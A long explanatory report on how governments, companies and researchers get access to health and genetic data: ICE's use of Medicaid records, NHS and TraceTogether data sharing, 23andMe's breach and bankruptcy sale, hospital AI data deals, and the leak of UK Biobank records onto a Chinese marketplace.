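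The medical privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 US law, let police obtain patient records in some circumstances, though many Americans assume otherwise. The rules bind doctors, hospitals and insurers, including Medicaid, but a hospital may hand over records without the patient's permission when another law requires it, or in response to a warrant, a court order or a grand jury subpoena. New Jersey police used a grand jury subpoena to get a newborn's blood.

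A hospital may also answer an agency's written demand, with no judge involved, if the information is relevant, the demand is specific and limited, and de-identified data would not be enough. When police only want to identify or find someone, such as a suspect or a missing person, the hospital may give them basic details like an address and date of birth, but not DNA.

Chhabria addressed HIPAA in one sentence, saying that it permits disclosure for law enforcement purposes "such as immigration enforcement". This is a fair reading, because HIPAA's definition of law enforcement includes civil and administrative cases, and overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation. HIPAA's condition that a demand be specific and limited fits an inquiry about one patient much better than a file on millions. But the condition doesn't apply when another law requires the disclosure, and Chhabria had read the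 1952 provision as such a law. The Privacy Act, which governs federal agencies' files, also has a law enforcement exception, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents.

HIPAA also stops protecting a record once it reaches an agency that the rules do not bind. ICE is one.

### Can CMS separate the records?

KFF noticed that T-MSIS may not show who is in the country unlawfully, which is a practical problem for the December order. The version researchers use sorts people into four groups.

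| Immigration status in T-MSIS | Who is in the group | Could CMS share it under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen or national | US citizens and nationals | No |
| "Qualified alien" | Permanent residents and some other lawful immigrants | No |
| Lawfully present under a children's health law | Lawfully resident children and pregnant women in some states | No |
| Emergency services only | Undocumented immigrants, permanent residents still in a five-year waiting period, and other lawful immigrants | Only the undocumented, whom the data do not mark |

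The researchers' files are also nearly two years old, so some people listed as unlawfully present may since have gained legal status. KFF expected the emergency-only group to include more lawful immigrants from October 2026, when a new law was due to remove many of them, including refugees, from full Medicaid. KFF acknowledged that CMS might have better data than it gives researchers.

The government's letters to the states suggest that it did not, or at least did not use them. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the letters. In February 2026, government lawyers wrote that ICE had based its requests on the deportation cases it was pursuing, but was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the unclear ones. In March they explained that CMS had sent information about everyone T-MSIS listed as a noncitizen, including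 permanent residents. ICE offered to filter the file itself, keeping only people with final deportation orders. By then ICE had already received everyone else's records, which the court had forbidden.

ICE could instead have sent CMS the names on its list of people with final deportation orders, and CMS could have looked them up and returned the addresses of those it found. Some matches would have been wrong, since people share names and birthdays, and CMS would have learned whom ICE was looking for. But the records of people who weren't matched would have stayed in the health department, and CMS could have counted and checked every request.

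### The copies

CMS could resume sharing the 22 states' data on 5 January 2026, the Associated Press reported. Two days later, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. On 26 March, the states asked the court to enforce its order. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the states' data for the time being (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Judge Chhabria warned that officials could not use the data unless they were careful enough with them. In late May, he paused the sharing, and ICE had to delete the data it should not have received.

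In July the Justice Department told the court that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the January file again while trying to send data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the file, searched more widely the next day, and found that about six employees still had the original copy. An ICE official, Alberto Briseno, wrote that he knew of no others but could not promise that the agency had found every version.

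The states then revealed that ICE had also used a Microsoft Teams chat to pass data to Palantir, a data analytics company. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that this alarmed the states because Palantir runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. In January, Fortune (2026) had quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that ICE used a Palantir tool with Medicaid data "to stalk people for arrest". Government lawyers had told the states in March that ICE had not loaded the January file into any enforcement database, and the disclosure about the chat does not prove otherwise.

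Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the data on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials knew that their contractors had done so, the officials said someone had deleted the data from the chat. Deleting a file from a chat does not delete copies that people have downloaded. The court had banned the use of these records and ICE had agreed to delete them, but the only way to find the remaining copies was for ICE to search its own computers and ask Palantir to do the same.

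The government meanwhile asked Chhabria to widen the order to cover most immigrants without permanent status. On 3 September he refused to let ICE have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about including two groups with temporary protection from deportation: people who came to the country as children and have deferred action, and people from countries the government has judged too dangerous for them to return to. "They are here lawfully," he said. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that he was unsure how the order should apply to people with deferred action and told the two sides to agree on its scope.

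The July 2025 agreement was due to expire six days after that ruling, but on Chhabria's reading CMS must share basic details whenever Homeland Security properly asks for them, even without an agreement. In April the National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, had filed a separate lawsuit alleging that the agencies still had not disclosed the full extent of what they share.

### England's tracing agreement

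In England, immigration officials sent names to the health service, much as ICE could have done. In January 2017, a memorandum of understanding took effect between the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, and NHS Digital, which then held national health service records. The Home Office would send details of someone it had lost track of and suspected of an immigration offence. NHS Digital would look for them in its patient register and could return their current address, date of birth and the date they had registered with a doctor, but it sent no medical information.

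The Home Office was already making these requests before the agreement. In the first 11 months of 2016 it made 8,127 requests and traced 5,854 people through them. An advantage of asking about one person at a time is that the requests and their results can be counted.

The legal power was weaker than the American one because the Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed NHS Digital to disclose information in connection with a criminal investigation but did not require it to. Ministers defended the arrangement, arguing that addresses are much less private than medical details and that people who use a taxpayer-funded service should expect the government to share their addresses. Parliament's health committee disagreed, pointing out that doctors' own guidance allows them to break confidentiality only for serious crime, and that patients give doctors their addresses in confidence. In January 2018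 the committee asked NHS Digital to stop sharing addresses, but NHS Digital and the government refused.

Ministers gave way that May, announcing during debate on a data protection bill that they would limit tracing to people facing deportation over serious crimes. The committee's chair, Sarah Wollaston, a former family doctor in the governing party, had proposed an amendment to the bill that would have restricted the sharing by law, and she had enough support to threaten the government with defeat. The Home Office was also in trouble over the Windrush scandal, in which it had treated long-settled Caribbean immigrants as if they were in the country illegally. After the announcement, Wollaston did not press the amendment. The agreement formally ended in November 2018, while the Migrants' Rights Network, a charity, was challenging it in court.

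The law allowed NHS Digital to share data but did not require it to, so ministers could change the policy without new legislation. A later government could have resumed sharing in the same way.

### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones running the app exchanged codes over Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days. Users who tested positive uploaded the codes, and health officials used them to work out whom to call. People without a suitable phone could carry a small device that did the same.

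Singapore's ministers said repeatedly that they would use data from the TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, in answer to a question in parliament, a home affairs minister, Desmond Tan, said that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code lets police order people to produce information, and TraceTogether data was not exempt. The minister responsible for the app, Vivian Balakrishnan, admitted the next day that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurances. By then, police had used the code to obtain TraceTogether data once, in a murder case.

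Nearly 80% of residents had joined, many of them after the government said they would soon need the app or the device to enter shops and workplaces. The public was angry, and the government could not easily ignore this, since contact tracing fails if people leave their phones at home. Within days the government promised a new law, which Parliament passed on 2 February. The law overrode the general police power and allowed investigators to use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. An official who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years.

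The law still allowed more than the original promise had, and some critics wanted no police access at all. But it was a stronger protection than England's, because a minister could not undo it alone and it addressed the conflict between the promise and the police's existing powers. CMS would need an act of Congress to make its old promise reliable in the same way.

### Do people stay away?

In all three countries, critics warned that sick people would avoid care or that healthy people would refuse to take part. Officials sometimes reply that nobody has proved this, but it is hard to prove because people who stay away leave no record of their reasons.

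In the KFF/New York Times 2025 Survey of Immigrants, 51% of immigrant adults were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. Fourteen percent said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of worries about immigration, as did 48% of those who were probably undocumented. The question about avoiding care covered every immigration worry, including arrest on the way to a clinic, so the survey cannot separate the effect of data sharing from fear of ICE in general.

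Medicaid officials from several states told Chhabria's court in sworn statements that people were leaving the programme, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The statements helped persuade Chhabria that the states faced irreparable harm. The officials know the programme well, but they were giving evidence for one side of a lawsuit.

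The Census Bureau's large household surveys ask people whether they have health coverage, so researchers can look for changes in enrolment without relying on anyone's account of their motives. Frightened people may still decline to answer, or answer wrongly. In a court brief, the National Health Law Program (2025) cites an analysis of census data from 2016 to 2019 by Randy Capps and colleagues at the Migration Policy Institute, a research group. They found that participation in Medicaid and other benefits fell about twice as fast among noncitizens as among citizens, and linked the difference to a proposed rule to make it harder for people who used benefits to get permanent residence. People who avoided benefits for that reason were worried about their residence applications, and might not have cared who saw their addresses.

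Two studies by economists come closer to isolating the effect of fear of enforcement. Tara Watson's *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014) compared places and periods with more and less immigration enforcement in the 1990s. More enforcement led noncitizen parents to enrol fewer of their children in Medicaid, even when the children were citizens. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang's *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018) studied Secure Communities, a programme that sent the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to immigration authorities. Because the programme reached counties at different times, the study could compare how the behaviour of Hispanic citizens and other citizens changed after it arrived. Hispanic citizens signed up less for food aid and for insurance under the Affordable Care Act, even though citizens cannot be deported. The drop was larger in households that included noncitizens,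 and sign-ups changed little in cities that limited their cooperation with Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

A 2023 Florida law required hospitals that accept Medicaid to ask patients about their immigration status, though patients could decline to answer and hospitals reported only totals. Politico reported in 2024 that the state's emergency Medicaid spending on undocumented immigrants had fallen by 54%. Without a comparison state, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from people avoiding care out of fear and how much came from people moving away or hospitals billing differently.

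There is therefore good evidence that immigration enforcement keeps eligible people, including citizens, out of health programmes, but only weak evidence on how much sharing health data adds to the effect. Researchers could now compare Medicaid enrolment in the 22 protected states with enrolment elsewhere, but the two groups differ in politics and in how generously they cover immigrants. A family in California may also not know that a court order protects its data, or may distrust the order after reading about the Teams chat.

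## Commercial licensing and the sale of data holders

Unlike police and immigration agencies, companies cannot legally compel a custodian to hand over health records, so they make deals instead. Suppose a hospital holds eye scans from 100,000 patients. It might pay a software company to run a program over the scans and flag the ones a doctor should see first. The company is processing data on the hospital's behalf, and the contract should stop it from using the scans for anything else. The hospital might instead license the scans to the company, which would use them to develop its own product and sell it to other hospitals. Someone might also buy the hospital and acquire the scans with it.

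Patients usually learn that outside companies process their data from a privacy notice that mentions unnamed "service providers", and neither American nor British law generally requires a hospital to ask them first. When a custodian licenses data, research volunteers have usually already read on a consent form that companies may use it and that volunteers will not share in any profits. Patients in routine care often hear nothing, because an American hospital can remove the identifiers and then license the records without permission. People who buy a consumer DNA test accept a privacy policy that allows their data to pass to a new owner if the company is sold, but few are likely to think about this until the company emails them about a sale.

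### What 23andMe's customers agreed to

23andMe, a Californian company that sells ancestry and health tests by post, has licensed its customers' data and has itself been sold. To open an account, customers had to tick a box saying they had read the terms of service and privacy statement, but they could tick it without opening either document.

Research was a separate choice, and about 84% of 15 million customers gave broad consent to it, according to 23andMe. The current form, 23andMe's *Research Consent Document*, covers topics from freckles to Parkinson's disease and describes the research as "open-ended". It lists drug companies among the possible collaborators and states that participants will receive nothing if their information leads to a profitable product. 23andMe's own researchers study individual records with the names removed, while outside collaborators normally see only summaries.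 To share individual records with outsiders, the company needs participants to agree to a second form, the *Individual Data Sharing Consent*. 23andMe may still use information from people who refuse or withdraw from research to improve its products.

In July 2018 the British drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought a $300 million stake in 23andMe, according to Fortune's *GlaxoSmithKline Is Acquiring a $300 Million Stake in Genetic-Testing Company 23andMe* (2018). The two companies also agreed to search 23andMe's data for drug targets, the molecules in the body that a medicine might act on. According to BioPharm International, the deal made GSK the exclusive partner for that work for four years, with an option for a fifth. GSK took up the option, and in 2023 it paid $20 million for another year's access, this time without exclusivity.

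Participants who read the form knew that a drug company might benefit. The current version of the form does not mention that one company might keep its competitors out for years, although a volunteer who joined to speed up medical research could reasonably care about that.

### The breach and the auction

In 2023 attackers broke into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe using passwords stolen from other websites. Many of the owners had switched on a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives, so the attackers could copy details of about 6.9 million people. As with police searches of genealogy sites, people were exposed through relatives they might never have met.

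Some of the data went on sale online. A lawsuit later alleged that 23andMe had failed to warn Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish customers that sellers were offering lists of them, according to Ruwitch's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe — and its trove of DNA data* (2025). State investigators found that the company had not required a second login step and had failed to deal with a massive spike in login attempts. It first denied the breach, then blamed customers' passwords, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026).

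The company was already struggling because few people need a second ancestry test, and the breach led to expensive legal claims. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets to pay creditors.

An auction that May drew seven bidders and opened at $52 million. Regeneron, an American drugmaker, won with $256 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policies. The runner-up, at $146 million, was the TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had just created to buy the company back. After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. The court allowed another round, and Regeneron did not raise its bid. TTAM's price came to about $23 for each of the 13 million remaining customers.

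On 9 June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop any sale of genetic data without each customer's consent, arguing that DNA is unlike the property normally sold in a bankruptcy. More than 30 states opposed the sale, counting those that objected in the bankruptcy case itself. Most dropped their opposition after TTAM won the auction and accepted conditions. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Supports Proposed Sale of 23andMe*, the coalition still objected to DNA being auctioned at all but was satisfied that the data would stay under the same management and policies. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah remained opposed. Meanwhile, 1.9 million customers, about one in eight, deleted their accounts.

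### Why the judge approved the sale

Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June 2025 in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. He first considered what the company had told its customers, because under the Bankruptcy Code a company whose privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal data can sell the data only after a court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and considered the circumstances. 23andMe had warned in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that customers' information might pass to a buyer of the business. But elsewhere on its website it assured customers that they controlled their genetic data, and until December 2022 it stated in bold type in a notice for Californians that it did not sell personal information.

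The parties had agreed to an ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), he thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer had understood what the privacy statement meant for a sale in bankruptcy. Walsh held that the sale should be judged by the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, read as a lawyer would read it, and that policy allowed 23andMe to sell.

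The company also claimed that a permissive privacy policy freed it from state law. Walsh rejected this, pointing out that it would let a bankrupt company sell customer records to a convicted identity thief even if a state had banned such sales. State genetic privacy laws therefore applied, and the five remaining states said theirs required 23andMe to get separate, express consent before transferring anyone's genetic data.

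The deal's structure avoided that requirement. 23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh reasoned that the move needed no consent because the laws could not sensibly require a company to ask millions of people before reorganising itself. He concluded that selling the subsidiary's shares did not need consent either. He called the deal a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense".

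Richards had recommended that Walsh require consent anyway, or at least let TTAM hold but not use each customer's data until that customer agreed. Walsh thought either rule would be futile, because TTAM could instead acquire 23andMe itself through a reorganisation plan. The data would then stay with the company, so customers would not have to be asked. That would cost about $20 million more, and TTAM's extra privacy promises would not apply. Walsh also declined to impose a duty to act in customers' best interests, because no one had worked out who would interpret or enforce it. He suggested that legislatures consider the idea.

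His reasoning is persuasive for this buyer, since customers would be dealing with the same staff under the same founder. *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), a commentary on the bankruptcy law blog Credit Slips, adds that restrictions like Richards's might serve the public but that Walsh had to apply the law Congress had written. The problem lies in that law and the state statutes, which regulate the movement of data from one company to another, so a buyer can avoid them by acquiring the company that already has the data. Walsh said his exception would not cover moving data to an affiliate that markets drugs, and he left the states' objections to Regeneron undecided. A drugmaker might therefore have had more difficulty completing a purchase, though perhaps not if it had used the reorganisation plan.

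Walsh knew of only one other company that had sold genetic data under the same part of the Bankruptcy Code. Invitae, a less famous medical testing company, did so in 2024. Nobody objected to that sale on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman, so it got none of the scrutiny that the 23andMe sale did.

### After the sale

TTAM agreed that customers could always delete their data and withdraw from research, and that it would not share personal information with insurers. It also agreed to obey privacy laws that exempt non-profits. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) lists further conditions, including a ban on sharing data with people or organisations tied to designated foreign adversaries. Any later buyer must adopt the same privacy commitments, which matters because a non-profit can also go bankrupt. These terms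 do not help customers who cannot delete their data because they have died or lost access to their accounts. Richards had proposed letting relatives delete a dead customer's data, but Walsh left that decision to TTAM.

The sale closed in July, and TTAM renamed itself the 23andMe Research Institute (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison issues updated consumer alert about 23andMe bankruptcy*, 2025). On 30 July the states dropped their lawsuit over ownership of the data (Mealey's, *After 23andMe’s Bankruptcy Sale, States Drop Suit Over Genetic Data Ownership*, 2025). California abandoned its appeal in August. In October the institute announced the privacy advisory board it had promised (23andMe, 2025).

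The institute is now trying to gather more data. In May 2026 it announced that customers testing a new service could link their medical records to their DNA and receive an AI health summary. Wojcicki wants 100 million users, and told Bloomberg that "particularly in an AI world, you want hundreds of millions" (Bloomberg Law, *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users*, 2026).

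The old company, renamed Chrome Holding, kept the sale money and the legal claims. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Walsh had authorised $46.75 million for customers affected by the breach. That would be less than $7 for each person whose data the attackers took, although only people who filed claims could be paid. The same month, 42 attorneys general accepted $18 million for allowed claims of $150 million because the estate had too little money, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). California sued separately. Walsh barred it from seeking money, but in October it secured a $6 million settlement, subject to his court's approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney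 General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026).

### Three hospital deals

23andMe's customers had at least bought something from the company and ticked a box about research. Patients whose data was part of three well-known hospital deals had gone to the hospital for treatment, and most learned of the deals from the news, if at all.

**Royal Free and DeepMind.** In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, agreed to send identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. Formally, DeepMind was only processing data for the trust. The trust relied on implied consent, the assumption that patients expect the people treating them to share information. But most of these patients did not have kidney failure, and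 DeepMind was using their records to test the app.

*New Scientist* revealed the scale of the deal in 2016. *Healthcare systems must get fair value for their data* (Bradley, Hemphill and colleagues, 2022) notes that Streams only ran an existing NHS formula, so some critics suspected that DeepMind really wanted the data for machine learning. No regulator found that it had used the data that way. In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, but did not fine it or order it to stop using the app. Google shut Streams down in 2021. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, sued on behalf of everyone affected. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because the data DeepMind had received varied too much from patient to patient for the court to treat them all as having suffered the same wrong.

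Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, licensed its archive of 25 million tissue slides to Paige, a start-up developing AI to diagnose cancer. The hospital said it would remove patients' identities, so it did not need their permission under HIPAA. In September 2018, Charles Ornstein and Katie Thomas revealed in *ProPublica* and *The New York Times* that the licence was exclusive and that hospital insiders had founded the company. The hospital, the head of its pathology department and a member of its executive board all owned shares. The hospital's pathologists complained that a few colleagues stood to profit from decades of everyone's work.

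The head of pathology said he would give up his stake, and the hospital barred its top executives from serving on the boards of drug and healthcare companies. The licence stayed in place, and in 2021 Paige won the first US approval for an AI product in pathology, a program that helps find prostate cancer. Patients treated in the 1990s could hardly have foreseen Paige or Tempus, a company that licenses patient data to drugmakers. Tempus bought Paige in August 2025 for about $81 million and acquired a dataset of nearly 7 million digitised slides.

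The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google records of its adult patients from 2010 to mid-2016 so that Google could train models to predict events such as readmission. In return, the university received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models. The records had no names but included treatment dates and doctors' notes. HIPAA lets hospitals share records with dates for research under a contract that forbids re-identification.

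Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that the licence was a payment for records the hospital had promised not to sell, and that Google could identify patients by matching treatment dates with location data from their phones. A district court dismissed his case in 2020 because he had not shown financial loss. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that he lacked standing to sue because he had not alleged that Google had identified him or anyone else. The court did not decide whether the deal was lawful. A patient in his position would have to show that Google had broken its promise, but only Google is in a good position to know whether it has.

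### Why contributors seldom share the profits

Dinerstein also argued that Google had taken something of value from him. American courts have been unsympathetic to such arguments since John Moore's case. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed Moore's spleen in 1976 to treat his leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, developed a valuable cell line from the tissue, and called Moore back for more samples for years without telling him why. The university patented the cell line in 1984.

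In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that Moore did not own his cells once they had left his body. It reasoned that the patented cell line was an invention distinct from his tissue. It also feared that if patients kept ownership, scientists could be sued for using samples they had obtained innocently. But the court let Moore sue his doctor, Golde, for hiding his financial interest, so patients had a right to be told about the money but no right to a share of it.

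The families in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003) had contributed much more to the research than Moore had. Their children had Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and the families gave a researcher tissue and money and helped him find other families. After he discovered the gene, the hospital patented it and charged for testing, which the families had expected to be cheap and widely available. A federal court in Florida rejected their property claim because they had given the tissue to research without keeping any right over it. The court let their claim for unjust enrichment, that the hospital had unfairly kept a benefit without paying for it, proceed because they had invested in the project almost as partners. The two sides then settled.

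In *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), the federal appeals court for Missouri held that patients who had donated samples to the university could not have them transferred elsewhere. William Catalona, a prostate cancer surgeon, had moved to another university and asked his patients to have their samples sent after him. About 6,000 signed letters agreeing. The court found that the patients had made a gift to Washington University, and that their right to withdraw let them stop taking part but not choose a new custodian. UK Biobank's consent form is meant to have the same result.

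In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her. Lacks, a Black woman of 31, died that year. Her cells became the first human line to keep growing indefinitely in a laboratory, and companies still sell them. In 2021, her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier. The estate claimed unjust enrichment rather than ownership, which avoided much of the reasoning in *Moore*. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023 on confidential terms. The estate then sued other companies, and in 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss its case against one of them, Ultragenyx.

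The Lacks settlements set no legal precedent, and another case with similar facts is unlikely. Modern donors have usually signed a document disclaiming any share of the profits, which makes it much harder to argue that those profits are unjust.

Legislatures can create property rights that courts will not, but those rights may achieve less than people expect. Texas argued to Walsh that its genetic privacy law gave residents a property interest in their samples and test results. He answered that customers could exercise control by deleting their accounts, and that the law did not require 23andMe to ask permission from those who did nothing.

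### Medicines and fair return

Drug companies have a good argument for access to health data. Most experimental drugs fail, often because the target has less to do with the disease than scientists thought. Genetic data can test that link before a drug is developed. In a study of American volunteers published in 2006, Black participants who had inherited a broken copy of a gene called *PCSK9* had low cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without one. Amgen and a partnership of Sanofi and Regeneron each developed a drug that blocks the protein the gene makes, and regulators approved both in 2015. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, across many diseases, drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

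In *Power drug development with evidence from the world's largest recontactable genetics community*, a 23andMe page for prospective clients, GSK's former head of research credits the two companies' partnership with starting more than 40 genetically supported drug programmes. This is an endorsement in an advertisement, and a drug programme may never produce a medicine. Still, no university could have taken 40 programmes through clinical trials, and patients benefit from a discovery only if someone develops it.

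The *PCSK9* drugs also show why people want a fair return. Public money paid for the study and volunteers gave blood, yet each drug cost over $14,000 a year in the United States at launch. Bradley and colleagues warn that taxpayers could pay twice for AI in the same way, first to collect the records and then to buy the product. They propose that health systems receive free use of the technology, a share of revenue or a stake in the company, and that contracts be public. They acknowledge that most ventures will never make a profit.

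Their own figures suggest that the money would be modest. They cite an estimate of £5 billion for the market value of the data held by the NHS in England, which is about £90 per person and would run the service for less than two weeks. Guaranteed access to products at a fair price is probably worth more. Owning shares in a company also creates a conflict of interest, as Memorial Sloan Kettering discovered. As custodian of its patients' data, a hospital decides what the company may have, but profiting from the company gives it a reason to be generous.

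Surveys find that people care about who wants their data and what the public will get in return. In a 2016 survey of about 2,000 people in Britain by Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, 61% would rather let companies use health data for research than lose the benefits, while 25% would not. Americans in the study described earlier were less willing to give blanket consent when companies might profit. People are less willing to share health data with technology companies; only 11% said they would in a 2018 survey by Rock Health, an American investment firm. *Foundations of Fairness* (2020), which covered NHS partnerships, found that 74% of people wanted the public involved in decisions about how the data are used.

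The 84% of 23andMe customers who joined its research seem more relaxed about commercial use of their data than the people in these surveys. But they had already chosen to send their saliva to a company, and they made the choice about research while signing up for something else. Many of them reconsidered when the company's bankruptcy brought wide press coverage of their data's commercial value.

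## How approved research access works, and how UK Biobank lost control of copies

For years, UK Biobank sent researchers de-identified copies of its participants' records to analyse on their own computers, whereas 23andMe rarely lets outsiders see individual records. UK Biobank had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects by mid-2024, according to an Oversight Committee report (UK Biobank, 2026). UK Biobank published the report after some of those records appeared for sale on a Chinese website.

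### From application to export

Suppose a university team wants to know whether poor sleep precedes dementia. UK Biobank first checks that each researcher belongs to a recognised research organisation and that neither they nor their university is under sanctions. The team then applies by describing the project, explaining why it is health research in the public interest, and choosing the data it needs. An access committee led by UK Biobank's board reviews applications, with advice from its own epidemiologists and from ethicists in Oxford.

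The team doesn't need its own ethics approval. As the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) explains, an independent ethics committee approves the biobank as a whole, and the biobank then decides who gets access. Defenders of broad consent rely heavily on ethical review of later projects, but UK Biobank does most of that review itself.

Next, the university signs a contract of up to three years, promising to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them at the end. The team gets the data only after the university signs. The team then analyses the data, takes out its results, publishes them and returns them to UK Biobank for others to use.

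Many British custodians organise these checks around the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics in 2003.

| The Five Safes | Question | Step | UK Biobank's main control before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Application and committee review | Approval only for health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Registration | Background checks |
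| Safe data | How easily could someone recognise a participant? | Preparing the data | Removing names and replacing them with codes |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | Contract, data release and analysis | A contract requiring the university to keep the data secure |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything about one person? | Export and publication | Review of publications |

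The controls on settings and outputs were weak, because a contract cannot stop anyone from copying a file and UK Biobank reviewed publications long after the data had left. A secure data environment is meant to deal with both problems. Researchers work inside a system the custodian controls. They cannot take anything away until someone has inspected it, a step called output checking.

UK Biobank's committee says the technology behind today's secure environments did not exist when the biobank opened to researchers in 2012. That is true of cloud systems that can serve tens of thousands of people worldwide. But the idea was not new, because the Office for National Statistics had been running a closed laboratory for sensitive data since the mid-2000s.

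### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or published results that anyone could download for free. Three seemed to offer participants' records.

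UK Biobank could trace these copies because it knew which participant codes it had given to each project, so a screenshot of a few rows could be enough to identify the project.

The listing in the email offered records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses. Staff traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there said a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered colleague's account.

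In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing showed codes belonging to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the project's lead researcher obtained the seller's dataset, UK Biobank's analysts found that it came from a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June, nobody had explained why a listing for one project's data showed another project's codes.

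UK Biobank asked the British government for help on 20 April, and Alibaba took the listings down. Three days later the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament about them, and UK Biobank shut its research platform to everyone. It banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals from further access. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), Murray said the data could include gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. That is much more than the invented Ann Marlow's pseudonymised record contained.

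The committee believes nobody bought the data, but Xianyu's records would not show a private handover, because the site carries only the advertisement and sellers deliver by other means, such as a cloud drive. The sellers were also able to deliver. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from the Tongji seller, and the Chao-Yang researcher obtained the dataset in the other case.

Much of the rest of the account comes from the hospitals, and UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify independently who took the data, how they did it or whether they deleted every copy. It does not know what the sellers wanted or who stood to gain. Its own monitoring had missed all the listings, and the risk expert the committee hired thought that UK Biobank might never have found out without the email. A later tip about MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, was still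 under investigation when the committee reported.

The most important unknown is how many other people exported records in the same way. UK Biobank had only begun reviewing download logs dating back to mid-2024, and the committee warned that they might be incomplete. In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential criticises the report for not analysing how many users had used the download function and what data they downloaded.

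The report describes several failures frankly, but the inquiry was internal. The committee's chair also chaired UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel. Separately, the Health Research Authority began investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the ethics approval, and the Information Commissioner's Office opened a criminal inquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence.

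### Why the download block failed

UK Biobank launched its cloud-based Research Analysis Platform for all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to send out. It never allowed anyone to download the genomes. Researchers could download other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for all research and marked the files it supplied there as non-downloadable, with a few exemptions.

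Researchers still needed to take their results out, so the platform let them download files they had created. It had no way to distinguish summary statistics from individual participants' records. Anyone with a login could open a protected file, copy its rows into a new file and download that as "results". UK Biobank believes this is roughly what happened in all three cases. Its rules prohibited this, and its compulsory training covered those rules, but the platform's operator checked for suspicious downloads only after they happened.

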